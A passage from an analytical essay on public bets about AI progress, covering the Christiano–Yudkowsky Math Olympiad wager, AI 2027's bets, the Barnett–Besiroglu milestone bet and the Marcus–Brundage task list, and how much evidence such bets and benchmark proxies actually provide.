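Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also take it as a sign that the future is harder to predict than he had thought.

Moving from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was counting a gold as one bit of evidence about 2040. Moving from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff multiplies the odds by 7/3, which is about 1.2 bits. If he gave a gold an 8% chance overall and it would move him from 30% to 50%, he must have thought a gold was about 13% likely if a hard takeoff was coming and about 6% likely otherwise.

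He didn't say what he would conclude if no AI won gold, but it can be calculated from his other numbers. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If *x* is his probability after no AI wins gold, then 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × *x* = 30%, which makes *x* about 28%. Four years without a gold would have lowered his probability by less than two percentage points.

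Christiano also described the bet's limits as evidence. He was testing an intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods there, so the result would be weak evidence about deep facts of intelligence. AI's Olympiad results showed almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so a sudden advance would not count against his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. Theorem proving also has little economic value, so a gold medal would be weak evidence about whether huge investment comes before the decisive jump.

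That covers much of what the two men disagree about, and it seems hard to reconcile with a 20-point rise in Christiano's probability of a hard takeoff. One possible explanation is that the rise had less to do with smoothness than with effort. He thought a gold medal would suggest that progress depends more on who bothers to try and how well they engineer than on steadily scaling up models.

He said a bronze or silver medal would not change his view, since he thought those more likely, at maybe 20%, and Yudkowsky had made no prediction about them. If AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, his view would shift in the same direction but by less.

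### The 2025 contest

Google DeepMind came close in 2024, but its silver medal did not count under Christiano's terms. Its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, although people had to translate the problems into formal languages and the computation took two to three days.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano commented on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market about the bet. He wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. On 12 July the market's probability of a gold was 45%.

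A week later, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. According to the announcement, which *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) reproduces, three former IMO medallists graded the proofs and agreed on 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Two days later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported the same score for a Google DeepMind model that worked in ordinary language within the same time limit. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had officially entered, and the IMO certified its result. This hardly mattered for the bet, because Christiano had said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

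Neither model solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem and therefore the hardest under Christiano's rule. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) called the outcome "not super clear cut" because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem. But Christiano had separately given the gold an 8% chance, and it happened. He was right about the hardest problem but gained nothing from it, because Yudkowsky had never given a probability to compare with his 4% on that problem.

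According to a later comment under Christiano's post, the Manifold market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result. The two bettors had never settled whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year, but the July result met both. By Christiano's own terms, though, this was the weaker kind of win. AI had won gold in one year out of four and had not solved the hardest problem, so his probability of a hard takeoff should have risen, but to less than 50%.

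That year's contest also had an unusual number of relatively easy problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which go up to 50 for the hardest problems. Chen rated problem 6 at 50, but he rated the five problems that the models solved at 25 or lower. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems rated that low. Google's systems had already solved a problem rated 30 in another competition and one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad, so the 2025 gold did not require any new mathematical ability. Epoch AI thought the advance was in reliability, since the models had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in the five they solved.

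The same models might have missed gold on a more typical set of problems. Because 2025 was the last contest that counted, Yudkowsky would then have lost the bet even though the AI systems were just as capable. Luck can decide any bet with a sharp threshold and a fixed date, which is another reason to treat one bit as an upper estimate.

### A few hours' thinking

In his original post, Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky won, he should get twice Christiano's weight. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, given how little effort either man had put into the Olympiad question. The commenter would have multiplied the odds by about 1.05 for a Yudkowsky win and 1.005 for a Christiano win. These updates are 0.07 and 0.007 bits, roughly a fourteenth and an eighteenth of what the stated probabilities imply.

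Christiano largely agreed. He replied that the calculation compares "Paul thinking for a few hours, and Eliezer thinking for a few hours", while people want to compare the two men's models of the world. He moved the sentence about doubling into a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update very much.

Christiano's own estimates show how much a few hours can matter. In July 2025, he recalled that his first snap judgment had been that a gold by 2025 was totally out of reach. He revised this a lot within the same week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, without seeing any progress in AI. If he had stopped at 4%, the gold would have been two bits of evidence for Yudkowsky's view, instead of the one bit it was at 8%, even though Christiano's theory of takeoff was the same in both cases.

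Christiano also thought the way they had found the question worked against him. He had offered to forecast almost anything, and Yudkowsky picked the forecast he most disagreed with. If someone makes forty forecasts and an opponent challenges the worst-looking one, that forecast is more likely than the others to contain an ordinary mistake, such as misremembering how hard the problems are. (Christiano, who competed in 2008, called this a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own domain.) Losing on it is weaker evidence about the forecaster's general outlook than losing on a question picked at random.

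One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance of a gold above 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion. If many people who expect a gradual takeoff would also have said 16% or more, the gold is evidence against Christiano's guess about theorem proving but doesn't favour Yudkowsky's view of takeoff over theirs.

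A designer can reduce this problem by having each side explain how its estimate follows from its view of takeoff, or by asking several people on each side for an estimate. If the estimates vary as much within one camp as between the camps, the question isn't testing the theories.

### How much to expect from a bet before it settles

One bit is what Yudkowsky earned by winning. Before the contests, he thought there was an 84% chance that he would lose 0.13 bits. To judge whether a bet is worth making, people need the average over both outcomes. If the true probability is *p* and the rival view says *q*, the expected information in favour of the true view is

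*p* · log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) · log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Each term is the chance of an outcome multiplied by the bits it yields. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, the Olympiad bet gives an expected 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits in his favour. If Christiano's 8% was right, it gives about 0.04 bits in Christiano's favour. The table compares this with other pairs of probabilities.

| True view | Rival view | Bits if the event happens | Bits if it doesn't | Expected bits |
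|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | +3.32 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 50% | +0.26 | −0.32 | 0.03 |
| 16% | 8% | +1.00 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 30% | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 10% | +3.17 | −3.17 | 2.54 |

A bet between someone who gives an event a 70% chance and someone who gives it 30% provides about ten times as much evidence on average as the Olympiad bet did, even though the most evidence a single outcome can provide is only slightly greater (1.22 bits against 1). Both outcomes of the 70/30 bet are informative, while a missing gold, the result both men expected, would have provided almost no evidence. A tenfold disagreement about a very rare event provides even less evidence on average than the Olympiad bet, although it provides a lot if the event happens.

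So bettors should look for questions with mid-range probabilities, where neither answer would shock everyone. But the two sides' estimates also have to be far apart. If one side says 60% and the other says 50%, both estimates are mid-range, but the bet would provide less evidence than the Math Olympiad bet.

Moving from even odds between two views to 10 to 1 requires about 3.3 bits of evidence. At 0.05 bits a bet, that would take about 67 independent bets on average, compared with about seven at 0.49 bits. Christiano said at the time that updates like these are slow and that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

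In the 2021 discussion, one participant suggested replacing gold with an easier result, so that Yudkowsky would put the probability well above 50% and Christiano would still put it below. Yudkowsky replied that he would find it very hard to name anything he thought 75% likely within five years and Christiano thought 25% likely. Someone who believes the near future is unpredictable will tend to give modest probabilities to many surprising events, and so can rarely offer a bet on something they think 70% likely and the other side thinks 30% likely.

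Betting on several levels of the same result would partly solve this problem. Christiano had already given 20% to bronze or silver and 8% to gold, leaving 72% for no medal. Suppose Yudkowsky had added one more number to his 16% for gold, giving 30% to bronze or silver and leaving 54% for no medal. The formula works for any number of outcomes, with one term for each. If Yudkowsky's figures were right, the expected information would be 0.11 bits, more than twice that from the bet on gold alone.

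### Many bets on one event

A larger portfolio helps only if the bets don't all depend on the same thing. AI 2027 ran into this problem when it asked for wagers.

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI automates AI research during 2027 and sets off an intelligence explosion. On its *About Us* page, the group offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on an important forecast. It also promised to look for a bet with anyone who disagreed with a forecast.

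A few weeks later, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reported that many people had offered bets and that the team had confirmed two. The team complained that most offers came down to "will there be an intelligence explosion in 2027-2028 or not?" and said it could only bet on that so many times before it got boring. Repeating the same bet also raises the stakes without adding information.

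Suppose Ana gives an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028 a 50% chance, and Ben gives it 10%. If Ana's probability is right, a bet on the explosion gives an average of 0.74 bits of evidence for her view over Ben's. They also bet on whether some AI company's revenue will pass $500 billion in 2028. Both think this is 90% likely if there is an explosion and 30% likely if there isn't, so Ana gives it 60% overall and Ben gives it 36%. By itself, this second bet would give 0.17 bits. But once they know whether the explosion happened, they agree about revenue, so the second bet adds nothing to the first, and the two together give 0.74 bits, not 0.91.

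The information from two bets is the information from the first plus whatever the second adds once the first outcome is known. An observer can add the bits from separate bets only if the outcomes are independent under each side's view. An observer who counts ten correlated wins as ten independent successes will end up too confident.

As a remedy, the team asked for conditional bets, of the form "if there's an intelligence explosion in 2027 - 2028, X will happen". If the condition fails, both people get their stakes back. Because the bet only counts if the explosion happens, it can't be a disguised bet on the explosion, and it reveals disagreements that the main question hides.

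The critics whom the post answered suggest several candidates for X. Max Harms expected many competitors racing each other, not one American company with a clear lead as in the scenario. He also thought companies would release their most advanced models rather than keep them private, as they do in the scenario. Steve Newman argued that at least one bottleneck would prevent AI research from speeding up anything like 250-fold, the figure he drew from the authors' forecast. His objection is close to the centre of the takeoff debate, because someone can agree with the authors about when AI will write software better than any human and still expect a gradual takeoff afterwards.

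Conditional bets often never run because their conditions aren't met. Suppose Ana and Ben add a bet on whether one company will be far ahead of its rivals if there is an explosion, with Ana at 70% and Ben at 30%. If the bet runs and Ana's number is right, it provides 0.49 bits of evidence on average. Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that it will run, so she should expect 0.24 bits from it. With Ben's estimate of 10%, the expected evidence falls to 0.05 bits. The best conditions are therefore ones that both sides think fairly likely.

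Some questions are less tied to the explosion even without a condition attached. The post defended a forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll against a critic who thought the figure too low. In January 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the authors, invited people to forecast benchmark scores, company revenues, AI's effect on researchers' productivity and public opinion over the coming year. The results could still move together, but a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

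### The two AI 2027 bets

Diego Basch bet the team $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the team's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Guillermo Rauch will judge the bet. The even odds imply that Basch thinks the chance of reaching the milestone by then is below 50%, and that the team, if it is betting to make money, thinks it is above 50%. Neither side stated a probability, so people won't be able to calculate how many bits the winner earned, the way they could for the Olympiad wager.

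The even odds were not clearly good for the team. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion was 2028 when the scenario came out. *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong critique, pointed out that the forecasters behind the scenario's timelines had median dates of 2028, 2030 or 2033 for a superhuman coder. An author replied that all of them thought 2027 was roughly the most likely year, and that the forecasters at 2028 and 2033 had not written the scenario. Someone whose median is 2030 thinks the milestone is less than 50% likely by the end of 2028 and should expect to lose money to Basch.

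Jan Kulveit bet the AI 2027 team that their scenario would turn out less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and which held up well. If judges decide in April 2028 that AI 2027 is at least as accurate, Kulveit pays $800, and otherwise he receives $100. He breaks even if his chance of winning is 8/9, or 89%, and the team breaks even at 11%. The post's writer still thought the team was "basically giving money away to Jan", which implies the writer put the team's chance below 11%. The judges will be drawn from Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and whichever three AIs are best at the time.

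Both bets are still running, but the team's forecasts have changed. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a closely related milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By his own estimates, he would have been the underdog against Basch at the start of the year and a slight favourite by spring. In November 2026 the project moved its forecasts earlier again, and the team now thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

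Kulveit's bet depends on how the whole scenario compares with events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's list of posts. That grading doesn't cover 2026 and 2027, the years that matter most to the comparison.

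## When the test measures something other than the disputed claim

The Olympiad bet was weak evidence partly because the two men's probabilities were so close. Other bets have a more basic problem. Nobody can directly measure whether AI is close to transforming the world, so bettors use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the claim they disagree about. If the proxy is poor, someone can lose the bet and still have no good reason to change their mind.

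### The Barnett–Besiroglu offer

In April 2022, a LessWrong post urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". The post gave a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu called this strongly overstated in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They bet that AI would meet no more than one of seven milestones, offering even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and asking for 3:1 in their favour for 1 January 2030.

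| Milestone | Barnett's view of it in hindsight | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Scores were already heading past 90%, and guessing earns 25% | Met by 2025 |
| A training run using 10³⁰ operations or costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would have been enough | Unclear |
| Over 90% on the MATH benchmark without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Met by 2025 |
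| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests | Met by 2025 |
| Gold at the Math Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably, at close to human speed | Probably right to doubt it | Not met |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in their lives | Not met |

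Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030, so he would break even on average if AI had a 75% chance of meeting at least two milestones by then.

By November 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Nobody had yet shown that AI had met any of the bet's milestones. GPT-4 averaged above 80% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in every subject. Shortly before conceding, Barnett said he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early.

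Because both men gave up early, nobody had to check the three benchmarks in the table against the exact terms. The training-run milestone is harder to judge. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025, but stressed that companies reveal too little for anyone to be sure.

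The dishwashing milestone requires a public demonstration with an error rate below 1%, in no more than 1.2 times the average human time. No demonstration appears to come close. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no deployed humanoid robot was "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human". The robot needn't be humanoid, but other kinds of household robot haven't met the milestone either. The driving milestone requires Tesla to publish an error rate that includes mistakes a human driver stepped in to prevent, and the company doesn't appear to have done so. A reader asked why the milestone named only Tesla, since a rival such as Waymo might get there first.

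### Did the bet contradict the post?

Some readers thought Barnett and Besiroglu were betting against something the post hadn't claimed. Someone who gives short timelines a 30% chance doesn't have to believe that AI will probably meet two of the milestones by 2026, or that it has more than a 75% chance of doing so by 2030. One reader roughly agreed with the post but wouldn't have taken the bet.

Barnett replied that the milestones fall well short of human-level AI, so the post's writer should give them a probability much higher than 30%. He said he would be "genuinely baffled" by someone who thought human-level AI was imminent while there were still no good self-driving cars or dishwashing robots.

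Suppose the writer gives short timelines a 30% chance, and thinks AI would then be 95% likely to meet two milestones by either deadline. Short timelines then contribute 0.3 × 95% = 28.5 percentage points to the overall probability of meeting two milestones. To accept even odds for 2026, the writer needs another 21.5 points from the 70% of cases in which dangerous AI isn't near, so AI must have at least a 31% chance of meeting two milestones in those cases. For the 2030 bet, that chance must be at least 66%. A person's willingness to bet therefore depends heavily on how easy the milestones would be even if timelines were long, which the post hadn't discussed.

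The writer also pictured dangerous AI differently, as a superb software engineer whose understanding of the physical world was not much better than that of 2022 systems. Another commenter thought an AI might become dictator of every country on earth while still being unable to wash dishes. Neither view implied that the two physical milestones would be met. In the world the writer had imagined, they thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely, and the two mathematics milestones were plausible. They retracted the post for being unconstructive and volunteered to take the 2026 bet.

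Barnett chose benchmarks because he considered them "fairly neutral markers between takeoff views". People who expect an abrupt takeoff also expect AI to do well on benchmarks first, even if it has had almost no economic effect by then. This neutrality is sensible for a bet about timelines, since people with either view of takeoff can take part. But it also means the result can't favour one view over the other.

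Losing the bet did not settle the disagreement about what benchmark scores mean. After conceding, Barnett said that over two years he had moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. One reader argued that he should now accept the post's window, roughly 2025 to 2029. Barnett refused because he still expected regulation, war or other setbacks to cause a long delay between impressive software and a transformed world. Although his dates had moved, he said that his fundamental model hadn't changed.

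### How a proxy can mislead

Companies train their models to score well on the tests that people watch. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic often puts this score first when it announces a model, and some people's job is to raise it. A higher score then reflects both better programming and more effort spent on this kind of problem, and a bettor can't easily tell how much each contributed.

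Test questions can also leak into the training data. Barnett and Besiroglu excluded results obtained that way, but outsiders rarely know what data a company trained on. In 2024 researchers reported that models did worse on new versions of the MATH problems, a sign that they had seen the originals. Commenters on the bet were only partly convinced, because the new versions may have been harder and the researchers hadn't tested people on them. Another team wrote new grade-school math problems to match an older benchmark and found little sign of memorization in the GPT and Claude models, but more in some others.

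AI may also miss a milestone because nobody cares about the task, so the result depends a lot on who tries. One of Barnett's readers suggested that top researchers might be able to program a dishwashing robot in a weekend but be too busy, or that a company might not want a photo of its robot holding a large knife. The reader also described a machine of vibrating trays, foam padding and a vertical wind tunnel that could put dishes away with almost no intelligence.

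A test can also be easier than its reputation. Barnett had believed MATH's creators and others who described it as a hard collection of competition problems. In mid-2022, after a Google model passed 50%, he downloaded the problems and found that many only required plugging numbers into a formula. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. He concluded that the problems were surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. He could have checked the problems and the earlier score before he offered the bet.

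But a test that is easy for a machine may still be hard for people. A reader disputed Barnett's claim that 80% on MMLU shows little, pointing out that average human raters score about 35% and experts about 90%. A score is useful for a bet to the extent that it predicts the disputed claim, and comparisons with humans are only a rough guide to that.

Finally, failing to meet a milestone can be much stronger evidence than meeting it. Barnett expected AI to pass every item on his list well before it reached human level, so success would be weak evidence that human-level AI was near, while failure would be strong evidence against it. Suppose people with short timelines gave AI a 95% chance of meeting two milestones by 2026, and people with long timelines gave it 60%. Success would favor short timelines by a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6, or about 0.7 bits. Failure would favor long timelines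 by 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, or 3 bits. With probabilities like these, Barnett and Besiroglu's opponents could easily win the bet without providing much evidence for short timelines, which seems to be what happened.

### Lists of tasks

One remedy is to bet on a varied list, so that no single bad test decides the result. This works only if the threshold is in the right place, because the threshold determines which item effectively decides the bet. Barnett and Besiroglu would lose as soon as AI met two of seven milestones, so the result depended on the second-easiest milestone and the five harder ones hardly mattered.

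The rule also makes the bet easier to lose than it looks. If the milestones were independent and each had a 23% chance of being met, the chance that AI would meet at least two is

1 − 0.77⁷ − 7 × 0.23 × 0.77⁶ ≈ 50%.

Someone who thought each milestone fairly unlikely could have been happy to bet against them at even odds. The milestones, like the basket of benchmarks discussed in 2021, are not really independent, so the true break-even figure is different. If the rule had also required AI to meet at least one physical milestone, Barnett and Besiroglu would have won the 2026 bet. But people who thought AI could be dangerous without robots would have had no reason to accept that rule.

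Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, put their threshold near the other end. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, named ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. If it can't, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. (Both have promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the result only decides which charity gets it.)

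Marcus and Brundage sorted the tasks by the kind of person who could do them:

- Ordinary adults: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn a new video game within hours.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
- The most capable people: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

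Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win, so AI must do at least two of the last four. An AI that did everything on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert could do, and also converted the proofs, would score seven, and Brundage would lose. One commenter thought that writing at Pulitzer level or making Nobel-level discoveries verged on superintelligence. The effect is the reverse of that in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet. A win for Brundage would be strong evidence that AI is very general, as both men agree, while a loss could mean anything from AI still being unreliable to AI doing most office work but not having written a great novel.

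Brundage and Marcus dealt with some of the problems with the earlier bet. Judges will ask whether a task is feasible at modest cost, for instance $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task won't fail merely because nobody has tried it. The AI may be adapted to each task, but ten separate systems don't count. The bettors left out physical tasks, partly so the result wouldn't depend on progress in hardware.

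The proof task had to be softened after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. An AI now has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into a form a computer can check, and it must get all 20 right. The papers rely mainly on results already in computer libraries. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would pass only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. A failure could therefore show that an AI is unreliable without showing that it can't do mathematics.

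The judges have not ruled on any of the tasks. At the end of 2025 Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, wrote that no system had solved more than four of them "(or maybe any)". In September 2026 he said the number was still "approximately zero", and complained in the same passage that AI makes things up. Marcus is one of the bettors, so his count is not neutral, and the range from zero to four shows how much the count depends on how reliable an AI must be. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

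Another option is to set two bars for the same task. *Hurtling through 2026*, a check on one such list of predictions, does this for computer games made by AI from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models judged that AI had probably met the low bar but clearly not the high one, which was ten hours of play as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, an admired text adventure. Betting on both bars would separate people who expect passable work from people who expect excellent work.

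### What the forecasts for 2025 got right

A survey of 421 forecasters allows a direct comparison between benchmarks and real-world effects. The forecasters, most of them fairly new to the field, made their predictions around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the results with the groups that ran the survey. Half expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

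| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55–72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
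| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers and technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters came close on most benchmarks but underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives $19.2 billion, far short of the result.

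Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Epoch AI noted that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines, because they think benchmarks are weak evidence of progress towards human-level AI. It considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of AI 2027 and Ege Erdil, who has argued that such AI is decades away. If so, a bet between them on next year's scores would not settle their main disagreement, whoever won. RE-Bench was designed to measure AI research skill, but its problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code.

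### How AI 2027's predictions held up

The scenario AI 2027 allows another comparison because it forecast benchmarks, money and research speedup on a single schedule. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project calculated how fast each measure was moving relative to that schedule. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

Progress relative to the scenario varied widely across the individual measures. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, not June. The valuation was growing at 44% of the predicted pace, and AI research speedup at 17%.

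Even the overall figure depends on how the graders combine the measures. Counting each prediction separately would have given an average of 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and the graders didn't want it to dominate the result. The choice of method alone would have decided a bet that progress was at least 70% as fast as AI 2027 predicted.

The 17% is also easy to misread. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the scenario's writers explained that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, but had graded progress against the original, higher starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecast has the speedup rising from 1.2 to 1.5, and the forecasters later decide that it began at 1.0 and has reached 1.25. Measured from the old starting point, the speedup has risen by 0.05 out of a predicted 0.3, or 17%. Measured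 from the new one, it has risen by 0.25, or 83%. People who disagree about takeoff could both cite this grading, one as evidence that AI speeds up research only a little and the other as evidence that the speedup is growing quickly.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70–90%, with research speedup still well behind the other measures. The scenario's worst prediction was about public concern, measured by a survey that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. The survey showed no increase in concern about AI. The team wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier.

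In the comments on AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a reader objected that the forecasters' impressions came from the sort of people who follow AI news, and that the survey deserved more trust. One forecaster agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust a measure chosen in advance over impressions formed afterwards. But he also suggested that public concern should not have counted towards the pace of AI progress, since AI doesn't improve faster because people have noticed it. Leaving it out would have moved the team's forecast earlier.

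That is a fair argument, but Barnett found faults in his tests only after they went against him. People look harder for flaws in a measure when they lose, and they can usually find some. Bettors can guard against this by writing down beforehand what each measure is supposed to show and which faults would disqualify it.

### The gap between scores and effects

Evidence from workplaces in 2026 points to a wide gap between AI's test scores and the work it gets done. In July, before the autumn's new models came out, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported that AI agents completed about one in four tasks in a University of California, Berkeley benchmark built from professionals' real assignments. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarized a study in which coding agents helped programmers write more code but not ship more software, because people still had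 to review all the code.

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue of about $60 billion a year. Lifland took the growth in revenue as a sign that many businesses were putting AI to use quickly. The host of Second Thoughts replied that the figure was very high for such a young technology but very low for AI as capable as the benchmark scores implied.

Two people who agree about next year's benchmark scores could therefore still bet on AI revenue, or on how much finished software AI will help ship. If AI companies reach the predicted scores, someone who thinks benchmarks are a good guide to economic impact should expect much larger effects than someone who thinks adoption is slow. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) takes the second view and argues that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.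 Employment and output figures could prove that wrong, but no benchmark result could.

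## What odds and market prices reveal about beliefs

Bettors who have chosen a measure still have to agree on odds, and those odds reveal less about their beliefs than readers tend to assume. The price of a bet is the break-even probability that both sides accept, so it is only a lower bound on the probability one bettor assigns to the event and an upper bound on the probability the other assigns.

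In the Olympiad wager, Christiano gave an AI gold medal a probability of a little under 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. A money bet at any price between those figures would have suited both. If they had signed one at 10%, a reader could have inferred from the price only that Yudkowsky's probability was above 10% and Christiano's was below it. Where the price falls between their probabilities depends on who bargains harder.

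Refused bets help narrow the range. If Ana will risk $3 to win $1 but won't risk $9 to win $1, her probability lies between 75% and 90%. A long enough series of offers would give a precise estimate, but bettors rarely publish the offers they turn down.

### When the bounds fail

These bounds assume that bettors care only about their average winnings, but most people also care about risk. Suppose Ana has $10,000 and values money logarithmically, meaning that doubling her savings would please her as much as halving them would hurt. Someone with these preferences stakes what the Kelly criterion recommends. If she risks $3 to win $1, she breaks even at a probability of 75%, as before. If she risks $6,000 to win $2,000, the odds are the same, but she breaks even at about 83%. She could therefore believe the probability is 80% and still refuse the large bet.

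Small stakes avoid this problem, but the money may then matter less to bettors than the trouble of writing the terms or the fun of taking part. Eli Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, accepted that pride is part of the reward for betting.

Hedging, which means taking a bet to offset a risk one already carries, can distort odds much more. Suppose Ben owns shares in AI companies. He will have $20,000 if their revenue passes some level next year and $10,000 if it doesn't, and he thinks a shortfall is 30% likely. If he values money as Ana does, a dollar is worth twice as much to him after a shortfall, so he should be willing to pay up to 46 cents for a contract that pays $1 if there is one. Someone who saw him pay 45 cents would conclude that he thought a shortfall was more than 45% likely.

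A bettor may also want to signal conviction. Suppose Ana thinks an event is 70% likely and publicly risks $800 to win $200 on it. She expects to lose $100 on average, but she may think the attention is worth it. The AI Futures Project's wager with Jan Kulveit may be partly this kind of bet, since the project's own post described the odds as a gift to him.

People may refuse a bet because they are risk averse, or accept one to hedge or to signal, so their choices are hard to interpret as evidence of what they believe. Stating a probability alongside the stake, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did, avoids much of this guesswork.

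### Betting as a check on loose talk

The best-known argument for betting is in the economist Alex Tabarrok's *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012). He wanted the election forecaster Nate Silver to bet publicly on the election, with the proceeds going to charity. To keep Silver impartial, he suggested that a blind trust bet part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and reveal the bet only after the election.

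Suppose the trust bets at the odds that Silver publishes. Because it picks sides at random, his average gain is zero whatever he publishes, and he has no reason to prefer either candidate. But his forecast does affect how much he stands to win or lose. If he believes the probability is *q* and publishes *p*, the average square of his gain or loss, per $1 contract, is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

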